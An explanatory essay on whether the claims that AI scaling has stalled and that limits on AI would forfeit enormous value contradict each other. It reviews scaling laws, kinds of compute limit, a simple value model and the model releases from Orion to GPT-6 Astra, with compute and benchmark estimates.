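# Claims that AI scaling has stalled and that limits on AI would forfeit enormous value

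## The two claims and when they contradict each other

Since 2023, governments, companies and researchers have argued over whether the law should limit the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from enormous quantities of it and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Proposed limits range from reporting requirements for developers to a complete halt on training anything stronger than what already exists. Two of the most common arguments against limits are in tension with each other. One is that making models bigger has stopped bringing worthwhile improvements, and the other is that limits would sacrifice enormous gains.

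The stall claim is that adding training compute, the computation used to make a model, no longer makes AI much more capable. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave a well-known version on a podcast in November 2024. He said half a dozen models had caught up with the old leader and were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities" (quoted in Benzinga, *AI Capabilities Plateauing, Say Andreessen Horowitz Founders*). The loss claim is that limits on AI would forfeit very large economic or strategic value. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, wrote in May 2026 that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*).

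If ten times more compute adds almost nothing, a law that forbids ten times more compute should take away almost nothing. An opponent of limits who makes both claims seems to assume that compute matters for the benefits of AI but no longer matters for the risks. But Andreessen and Sacks are two people who spoke eighteen months apart, and Sacks was talking about all AI progress, while Andreessen was talking about how much better each new generation of models was. Whether two statements contradict each other depends on details like these and on how developers make models better. Whether scaling did stall is a separate question, because the two claims can contradict each other even if one of them is true.

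### Compute, loss and diminishing returns

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a paper largely from OpenAI, estimates the total at about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) processed in training. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

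Much of this normally goes on pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text or other data. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model problems and rewards correct answers. Many stall claims cover pretraining alone. Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI told a conference in November 2024 that "we've hit a wall on pre-training", yet Newcomer's account of the event, *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*, has "No Wall on AI Progress" in its title. Someone who agrees with Wang about pretraining can still forecast rapid progress from other sources.

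A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into it. The usual measure of performance is the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen before, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data and a well-chosen model size,

L = (C₀ / C)^α, with α about 0.05,

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on such things as the vocabulary. The exponent is tiny. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. To halve the loss a developer needs 2^20 times as much compute, roughly a million times. The philosopher Toby Ord stressed that million in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* the complaint is that the famous graphs hide it: both axes are logarithmic, so a very slow improvement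 looks like a steady march downwards.

The form in current use adds a floor. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes it as

L(C) = L∞ + K·C^(−α),

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove and K is a constant (Zhao uses a different letter). A developer can therefore run into trouble in two ways, because the exponent is small or because the loss is already close to the floor. Zhao also cautions against taking the word "law" literally. The formula is a regularity that researchers have measured for a given architecture, mixture of data and training procedure, and the slope can change when any of these do. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend in their own runs but wrote that performance must flatten eventually.

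Diminishing returns, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the one before, have been known since 2020. Pointing them out is not the same as claiming that scaling has stalled, because the gains can shrink without reaching zero and may still be worth a great deal.

Loss is also an odd thing to care about for its own sake, so Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, tried to convert it into something more familiar. Lohn took OpenAI's published results on how often models of different sizes solve programming problems and assumed that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had cost $100 million in compute. Under that assumption, a $10 million model writes a working program about 65% of the time and a $100 million model about 75%. Extrapolating past the data gave about 80% for $1 billion and 90%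 for $1 trillion. The first tenfold increase in spending therefore adds ten points and the next adds about five, while the last ten points take a further thousandfold increase.

These figures are three years old and describe one test under the methods of 2023. They were a poor guide to the best available performance even when Lohn wrote, because the record on the same test was already 94.4%. The people who set that record had used GPT-4 more cleverly and had not trained a larger model. Training costs have also changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute costs about $500 million for a current frontier run and will cost $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. The shape of Lohn's curve still holds, as does the observation that people got around it by ingenuity.

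Small gains can still be valuable when the curve looks flat. Lohn notes that they can "unlock" a complex task such as multiplication, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose an answer has twenty digits. A model that gets each digit right 95% of the time produces a correct answer about 36% of the time, and at 99% per digit that rises to 82%. A modest change in loss has made an unreliable tool fairly reliable. Lohn applies the point to both valuable and risky abilities, so both sides of the debate can use it.

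Someone who believes the strict stall claim should also expect companies to stop scaling on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scenario in which ever larger investments yield the same rate of improvement, the revenue doesn't come, and firms cut back sharply, slowing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. A cap on training runs would then mostly forbid training that investors were about to stop funding anyway.

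### Kinds of limit

"Regulation" and "slowing down" cover at least five different things, and the stall claim bears on them very unevenly.

A compute cap is a ceiling on the compute used in a training run or held by one developer. It is the limit that the stall claim addresses directly. Such caps are much rarer than the attention to compute thresholds suggests. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the main thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, set a threshold of 10^26. Neither is a cap, and a developer who crosses the European threshold must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may then train a model ten times larger.

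These are approval or safety duties, and their cost has little to do with whether larger models are better. On the blog Strange Loop Canon, one party to a dispute over American proposals put the cost at about 1% of what a developer spends on training, after asking people at AI labs to allow for complexity, staff and delay. For a $500 million run, that is $5 million. The objection was that safety work can't be separated from an organisation's other work, and that the extra coordination slows everything else down. If the objection is right, the duties could be expensive even if scaling had stalled, because they would also slow the search for better methods.

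A pause is a halt to training beyond a stated level, for a set time or until some condition holds. Proposed pauses vary greatly in scope. The best-known proposal, from 2023, was for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate that followed, reports the view that companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big model anyway. It also reports the worry about "compute overhang", in which methods and hardware keep improving during a pause, so developers have more to work with when it ends. Overhang is usually an argument that pauses are unsafe, but it also affects the loss claim. If developers can catch up, a pause delays value, and the only loss comes from the delay. At the other extreme, the essay *We're not ready* describes a global pause on general improvement of AI by any route and on building more of the hardware. Its author would choose this if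 everyone shared the same view of the risks. Even if pretraining had flattened, that alone would not make the loss from such a pause small.

How chips are used during a pause also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models when a pause reduces danger, distinguishes a pause that shifts research compute into safety work from one that shifts it all into inference, the running of finished models to answer requests. In the second case, users would have more AI available during the pause.

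Limits on use restrict what people may do with existing models, for example by banning them in particular settings or taxing each token. A stall in scaling would not reduce the value these limits forfeit. If anything, they would forfeit a larger share of AI's value, because no better models would be coming.

Limits on data centres affect every use of the chips inside them. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of how best to power data centres, values lost time at the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip, $2.40 an hour, because large operators move their chips between frontier training, fine-tuning and routine inference. A grid connection can take four years in a congested region, two years longer than faster alternatives. At $2.40 an hour, a two-year delay forfeits about $42,000 of service per chip, before discounting. A stall in training would leave most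 uses of the chip unaffected.

Some proposals don't fit neatly into one category. The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, rejects token taxes, data-centre moratoriums and six-month training pauses as standalone measures. It proposes a cap on the total compute that a company may put into internal research and development, with a progressive tax below the cap. This is a compute cap by name, but its stated purpose is to slow the discovery of better algorithms, so it differs from a limit on the size of a single training run.

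### A simple model

Let V be the yearly value of AI, and suppose that it depends on three things:

V = V(A × C, M).

C is training compute. A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a better training recipe reaches the same performance with half the compute. M is the method, the general way of building and training the model. A × C is often called effective compute. Lu (2026) argues for something close to this reading in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*. On Lu's account, the compute in the classical scaling laws is "logical compute", and the practical burden depends on both the exponent of the loss curve and how efficiently physical resources supply that compute.

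Because V depends on A and C only through their product, a 10% rise in either has the same effect on V. If value is flat in C, it is also flat in A. An opponent of caps therefore can't claim both that larger runs are useless and that caps would forfeit great benefits from efficiency gains, because under a stall extra effective compute is useless however a developer gets it. Efficiency does make existing abilities cheaper, which adds value because more people use them. But a ceiling on training compute does not prevent this and may even encourage it.

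If the curve is still rising, efficiency gains partly make up for a cap on compute. CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, judged that restrictions on compute would slow the spread of capabilities without halting it, since better algorithms let developers train equivalent systems with less compute. If compute C is fixed and algorithmic efficiency A grows threefold a year (an invented rate), a developer's effective compute grows tenfold in a little over two years. The cap then puts the developer about that far behind where it would otherwise have been. Opponents who call caps futile for this reason are assuming that the curve is still rising, and their argument is also a reason to think that a cap would forfeit less than the whole value of the forbidden runs.

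Only a change in M moves the curve itself. The obvious example is the turn to "reasoning" models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The line between an efficiency gain and a new method is not always sharp, but a workable test is whether the old recipe could have reached the same result with more compute. If so, the advance belongs to A. The most natural way to hold both claims is to say that pretraining is finished, that the next gains will come from new methods, and that limits would stifle those methods.

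Whether a particular limit would hold back new methods depends on what it covers, since they also need compute for experiments and reinforcement learning. A cap that counts only pretraining would not restrict them, whereas a cap on all research compute would restrict them severely. Caputo points out that the European threshold refers to cumulative training compute, and that it is unclear how far this wording covers reasoning systems. Caputo's own use of the stall claim is consistent. He worries that thresholds tied to pretraining will miss the systems that matter if progress moves elsewhere, and one can believe that without believing that limits are ruinous.

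The last ingredient is deployment value, the value that comes from using models that already exist. In a forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asks how much growth would be lost per year if frontier training stopped, but the parameters of the best current models were published and people kept fine-tuning them modestly, improving the software around them and reorganising their companies. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of this question.

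*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), an amateur model by the blogger Bayesian Investor, estimates the effect of a two-year international pause from 2028 that cuts spending on training by 90%. The S&P 500 would immediately fall by 22.2% if a quarter of AI's near-term value needs new frontier training runs, and by 31.2% if 80% does. However, these figures measure only share prices, and they rest on a forecast that economic growth without a pause would climb to 30% a year by 2040, so someone who thinks that AI has stalled can't consistently cite them.

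### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Today's AI is worth 100 a year. Ten times more training compute would add 2 a year if the stall claim is true and 40 if it is false. New methods, which do not depend on larger runs, would add another 30. The table shows how much value a limit would forfeit each year, compared with no limit.

| Situation | Value lost per year |
|---|---|
| Cap on training compute, stall claim true | 2 |
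| Cap on training compute, stall claim false | 40 |
| Stall claim true, but the cap also halves the gain from new methods | 2 + 15 = 17 |
| Stall claim true, but the limit also cuts use of existing models by a fifth | 2 + 20 = 22 |
| Cap on training compute, 25% chance that the stall claim is false | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 40 = 11.5 |

The top row shows the plain contradiction, in which a speaker believes the stall claim, faces a cap only on training compute, and predicts a loss on the scale of 40. The third and fourth rows show how a speaker can avoid it. To get to 17, the speaker has to explain how a limit on the size of runs would hold back new methods. To get to 22, the speaker has to mean a limit that applies to existing models, and then the objection is to that feature of the limit, which a lawmaker could remove. The example also leaves out the cost of the forbidden runs. If the tenfold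 run would have cost 5 a year and added 2, the cap saves 3 on net.

### The argument from uncertainty

The bottom row probably contains the best argument available to someone who wants to make both claims. Nobody knows for certain whether scaling has stalled. If there is a one-in-four chance that it has not, the expected loss from a cap is 11.5 a year, nearly six times the loss if a stall were certain. Being able to do a large run has value even if the run is not expected to pay off, just as a financial option has value even when its holder will probably never use it.

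The argument works only for a speaker who states the stall claim as a probability. Someone who says without qualification that "scaling has hit a wall" cannot consistently argue for insuring against being wrong. In the example, the expected loss reaches 10 a year when the chance of being wrong is about 21%, but is only 3.9 for a speaker who is 95% sure of the stall.

The value lost also depends on how long a limit lasts, since a permanent cap gives up the option altogether while a two-year pause postpones it. Developers may also be able to learn whether the stall claim is false without breaking a cap because, as both Lohn and Zhao explain, scaling laws let them forecast a large model by training a series of small ones. A cap that could be revised in light of such forecasts would preserve a good part of the option. Some of the value would still be lost, because Lohn adds that researchers have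 not found power laws for every ability of interest.

A deeper difficulty is that if scaling still works, it will lead to much more capable systems, with any dangers they bring as well as their benefits. The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues in an article from Stanford GSB (2026), the university's business school, that even a 1% probability of catastrophe justifies economically large measures. By the standard arithmetic for safety rules, if a statistical life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to a person, which is more than yearly US output per head ($86,000). An opponent of limits who asks lawmakers to weigh a 25% chance of forgone gains must also let them weigh the risks that come with the same 25%. The only way I can see round this is to argue that the risks would be small even if scaling worked, and that argument doesn't depend on the claim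 that scaling has stalled.

### Which value is at stake

The loss claim can refer to different kinds of value, and some of them would remain even if scaling had stalled. Sacks's remark in May 2026 was about investment. According to Bove's article, spending on computers, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth rate in the first quarter, which is the source of Sacks's 75% figure. The money companies spend on building AI counts towards output in the year they spend it, even if the resulting models are no better than the old ones. So the two claims are compatible here, but if scaling had stalled, the spending would be a poor investment and would eventually end even without limits on AI.

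Estimates of the value of using AI differ so widely that "enormous value" means little without a number. In a 2026 working paper, Wachter contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who expects AI to compress decades of scientific progress into years. Someone whose estimate is near Acemoglu's can easily claim that scaling has stalled, but by that estimate, limits on AI would forfeit very little value.

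Limits on AI could also forfeit strategic value. In January 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reported Sacks's warning that the United States might fall behind. If AI development is a race, the distance between rivals is what counts, so even a small advantage could matter a great deal when the contest is close. This is a real reply to the charge of contradiction, but a stall should still reduce the value of winning. If ten times more compute brings almost no improvement, a rival who uses it gains almost nothing, and the lead must come from something else, such as new methods or faster adoption.

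*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or accept a mutual pause. A stable pause is possible under a wider range of conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also makes pausing rational in more cases, because neither state can be sure that racing would succeed, while certainty that it is possible encourages racing. These results depend on both states being free to stop together, so they don't support a limit that binds only one country.

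### Questions for each case

With all this in hand, a charge of contradiction has to pass four tests.

1. Did the same speaker make both claims? Partners in one firm, or officials in one administration, may simply disagree with each other.
2. Did the speaker make them at about the same time? Someone who announced a wall in 2024 and saw reasoning models arrive afterwards may have changed their mind, which is to their credit if they say so.
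3. Do both claims concern the same kind of limit? A stall in pretraining is relevant to a cap on training runs and nearly irrelevant to a moratorium on data centres.
4. Does the value that the speaker fears losing come from larger models, or from new methods, existing models, investment spending or a lead over China?

Advocates of limits face a similar question of consistency when they call AI both overhyped and dangerous. In a forum comment, Tan puts a version of it to the pause movement, whose plan to stop bigger training runs seems to make sense only if progress comes from them.

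## From Orion to GPT-6: whether AI scaling stalled

Andreessen made his remark about a ceiling in November 2024, during a run of news stories about disappointing new models. People who talked of a stall then and afterwards could mean that pretraining was bringing smaller returns, that the best models had stopped becoming more capable, or that AI was not earning back what companies spent on it. The claim about money depends on revenue and adoption, so capability tests won't settle it. The claims about pretraining and capability are easier to check, and the answers differ.

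### Orion

Early that month The Information, a technology news site, reported on Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, which summarised the story, Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and was not consistently better at programming. In a follow-up, The Information pointed to a comment by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was prioritising o1, its first reasoning model. The Information now took this as a sign that ordinary GPT models were improving more slowly. Within days, Reuters and Bloomberg also reported diminishing returns at several leading companies.

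Booth (2024) reports in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* that Anthropic had improved its medium-sized model, Claude Sonnet, until it was more capable than the larger Claude Opus. Anthropic had promised a new Opus by the end of the year, but Amodei would no longer give a date. Google had updated Gemini Pro but not the larger Gemini Ultra. This is fairly weak evidence of a stall. A company may hold back a large model because it disappoints, because it costs too much to run, or because customers are happy with the smaller one.

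The people making public statements all had something at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had once believed strongly in scaling, said that the gains from bigger models had levelled off. That December he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". TechCrunch's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 'Orion,' its largest AI model yet* quotes this remark and his explanation, "peak data", meaning that the supply of fresh text for models to learn from was running out. Booth noted that Sutskever's new company had less money and computing power than its rivals and would benefit if scale stopped mattering. Anthropic, by contrast, said it had seen no departure from the scaling laws, and Amodei admitted that the company would have "failed deeply" if it couldn't produce more powerful models. Altman posted "there is no wall" when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had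 been predicting a wall since 2022, announced that he had been right.

Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI trends, told Booth that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected too much. GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3 and used about a hundred times the compute. Another step of that size would take up to a million GPUs, the specialised chips used to train models, and nobody had a cluster that large.

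Orion was a smaller step up in training compute than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, probably about tenfold. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a tenfold step cuts the loss by 11%, while a hundredfold step, like the one to GPT-4, cuts it by about 21%. So even if scaling was working exactly as before, people should have expected Orion to bring roughly half the improvement that GPT-4 did.

### GPT-4.5

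On 12 February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, its "last non-chain-of-thought model", in a post that the programmer Willison (2025) copied onto a blog. A chain of thought is the working that a reasoning model writes out.

Orion's release as GPT-4.5 two weeks later was muted. Two former employees told Kahn (2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*) that OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board leap that name would have implied. Altman warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", and Marcus called it "a nothing burger". OpenAI wrote in the accompanying technical paper that it was "not a frontier model", then deleted the line a few hours later. The company charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for its existing model, GPT-4o, and was unsure whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers.

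According to test scores collected by Data Phoenix, GPT-4.5 solved 38% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. GPT-4o solved 30.7%, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 61% at its highest setting. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 invented answers 37.1% of the time, against 59.8% for GPT-4o and 80.3% for o3-mini. The extra pretraining gave GPT-4.5 more factual knowledge and made it invent fewer answers, but the far cheaper o3-mini easily beat it at work that proceeds in steps.

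It is harder to tell whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling trend. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated the trend from eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Because Meta built them so close together, the differences between them should come mostly from compute rather than better training recipes. Extrapolating from these models, and assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 landed on or slightly above the trend.

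This probably makes pretraining look a little better than it is. Training recipes improved in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so a model with ten times the compute and a better recipe should have landed well above a trend that reflects compute alone.

The factor of ten is also uncertain. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, only three times as much. But Epoch inferred the GPT-4.5 figure from the model's test scores, so using it to judge whether those scores were good for the compute would be circular. In checks against models whose compute is known, the method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Elsewhere, Epoch estimates that training GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If a chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and training achieves a third of that, the total is between 1 × 10^26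 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 5 to 23 times GPT-4. Across that range, GPT-4.5 could have been above or below the trend.

### GPT-5 and the test that did not happen

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The launch went badly, and many people who had waited two and a half years for another advance as large as GPT-4 were disappointed, although the model was among the best available and use of OpenAI's products rose after the release. Commentators and some officials in Washington concluded that the whole field was stalling. GPT-5's modest improvement would have been strong evidence of a stall if the model had used about a hundred times more training compute than GPT-4, as each earlier whole-number release had compared with the one before.

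But GPT-5 very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The reason is a change in post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining. Until late 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Then they learned to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and found that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

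Epoch gives the example of a hypothetical model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training gives the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch estimated the tenfold saving in pretraining from limited data, and it varies from one test to another, but even a much smaller saving would explain why OpenAI focused on post-training.

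OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because this would have taken many more experiments and much more high-quality training data, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from autumn 2025, Josh You of Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. Continuing the old pattern would have meant a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, which needed at least 200,000 of those GPUs and probably more. That would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

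GPT-5 therefore did not test what a much larger training run could do, but it showed that a developer could build a better model with a smaller final run. This affects estimates of how much value limits on AI would forfeit, because a cap on individual runs at GPT-4.5's level would not have prevented GPT-5. A cap on all research compute might have prevented it, because final training runs took only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion that Epoch estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Epoch puts the 2025 figure at about $9 billion.

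Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the closest thing to a test of scaling that year. Epoch AI estimates that its training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most in Epoch's records. Yet Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which used less compute. Lohn, whose cost curve was discussed earlier, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Grok 4 alone can't show whether more pretraining would have brought little improvement or xAI's training methods were worse than its rivals'.

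Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5 because developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of the pretraining compute budget matches it in eight months. After that, doing much more post-training requires a much larger run. Epoch allowed that shortages of data and of good training exercises might prevent this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more certain, telling Fortune (2025) in November that "there's no bend in the scaling laws".

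### The models of 2026

Two large models followed in 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April as the start of a new tier above Opus, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the model as the product of its largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Epoch's forecast for GPT-6 proved correct.

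Neither company has published a compute figure. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. Outside estimates for Mythos work backwards from the number of chips Anthropic had. If Astra was trained on 100,000 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each capable of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, for three months at a third of that speed, the total would be roughly 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The three months is a guess, so the true figure could easily be double or half that.

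| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and duration |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 | Chips and duration |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative, from related models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's largest known run |
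| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's analysis |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | 5 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 | Anthropic's supply of chips |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 6.5 × 10^26 | The rough calculation above |

You expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. If the higher estimates for Mythos are right, Anthropic did one slightly before then.

These models' benchmark scores contradict the claim that capability had stalled. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch launched in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert questions from many disciplines,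 and reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Neither comparison is quite like for like. Epoch revised FrontierMath between the early and later scores. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that mistakes were widespread, so the early models may have lost marks for correct answers. But even if every faulty problem was impossible to get right, a score of 5% would correspond to less than 9% on a clean test, still far below 97.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.2 had tools and the models of early 2025 did not, which accounts for some unknown part of the gain.

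Progress was uneven, though, even between consecutive OpenAI models. The scores below are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 (attacks on recently found software flaws) | 5.5% | 39.0% |
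| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The bottom rows could support the view that larger runs bring little. OpenAI's largest run ever moved a broad index by 0.3 points, and the index had room to rise, because Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on it. The science and security scores could support the opposite view. The flaws in the ExploitBench row are only a few months old, so Astra's training data is unlikely to have included the answers.

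Epoch's combined measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows a larger step. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Epoch had earlier given 143 to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and 155 to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The best score rose by about 12 points in under nine months and then by 11 in seven. Epoch may have adjusted the scale during that time, but these scores don't look like a slowdown.

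### Who still expected a slowdown

By 2026 the arguments that AI progress was slowing had changed, and some people questioned the size of particular jumps. Mythos appeared two months after Opus 4.6, but its gain on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index equaled about eight months of earlier progress. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive jump. Others found that Anthropic's scores for older models were about 2.5 points lower than Epoch's. If so, the same correction applies to Mythos, and the jump stays the same size.

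Another objection was that the jump was real but would not recur, because it came from Anthropic's move to a larger class of model. Progress would return to its usual pace once compute growth did. The later releases only partly fit this prediction. Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam (65.0% versus 63.8%), but Fable 5.2 then added nine points.

The more serious argument is about the supply of chips. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that most AI compute probably did not go to frontier AI, so the leading companies could grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share. They may be unable to keep doing this within a few years. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both rates continued, the share of the world's chips needed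 for a frontier run would double every year, and a run that took 5% today would need all of them in a little over four years. To keep up the pace, companies would have to speed up a build-out that already costs nearly $1 trillion a year.

One reply is that counting operations understates what new chips can do. Epoch found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The extra capacity is more useful for running models than for training bigger ones, although training with reinforcement learning also involves running a model many times. Better algorithms would also reduce the slowdown.

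This forecast differs from the stall claim and in one respect contradicts it. Epoch expects capability to grow more slowly because companies won't be able to add compute as fast as before, which makes sense only if adding compute still improves capability. Someone who accepts the forecast can consistently argue that a cap on compute would forfeit a lot of value, at least until chips run short.

### What the record shows about compute

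The evidence shows only that returns to pretraining were diminishing, as they had been all along. There is no good evidence that GPT-4.5 fell below the scaling curve. In late 2024, reinforcement learning began to offer similar gains for a fraction of the cost, so another tenfold increase in pretraining was a poor use of scarce chips until post-training became expensive too. Sutskever's prediction that pretraining "as we know it" would end has held up better than Marcus's claim of a "wall", since OpenAI did stop releasing plain pretrained models as its flagships.

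That does not support the claim that more training compute in general has stopped improving models. Compute for reinforcement learning is training compute, and Epoch argued that adding more of it worked unusually well in 2025.

The benchmark gains of 2026 are much better evidence that capability improved than that compute caused the improvement. OpenAI credits Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and it used other models to help supervise the training. Brockman says that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers would need several models that differ in size and little else, like the Llama 3 family. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published anything comparable for Astra or Mythos, so outsiders cannot tell whether compute accounted for most of the improvement or a small part of it.

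It may not be possible to divide the credit between compute and new methods. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, told Booth in 2024 that "at every order of magnitude scale up, different innovations have to be found". If he is right, the two are worth much more together than apart, so a limit on either would also forfeit part of the other's value.

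## Andreessen Horowitz and California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

Andreessen's remark about a ceiling came five weeks after his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), won a fight over AI regulation in California. The firm had spent more than a year warning about what would be lost by limiting AI, and Andreessen had written the most dramatic of the warnings. Because he made both claims himself, they can't be explained away as coming from unconnected people. But the dates still matter, as does the kind of limit the firm was fighting.

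### The essays of 2023

In June 2023 a16z published Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he called developing AI "a moral obligation". He mainly feared losing economic growth. He thought AI might bring the largest boom in history if companies could use it freely, because workers with better tools produce and earn more. He also called a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk. The proposals he attacked were drastic, such as banning AI development or bombing data centres.

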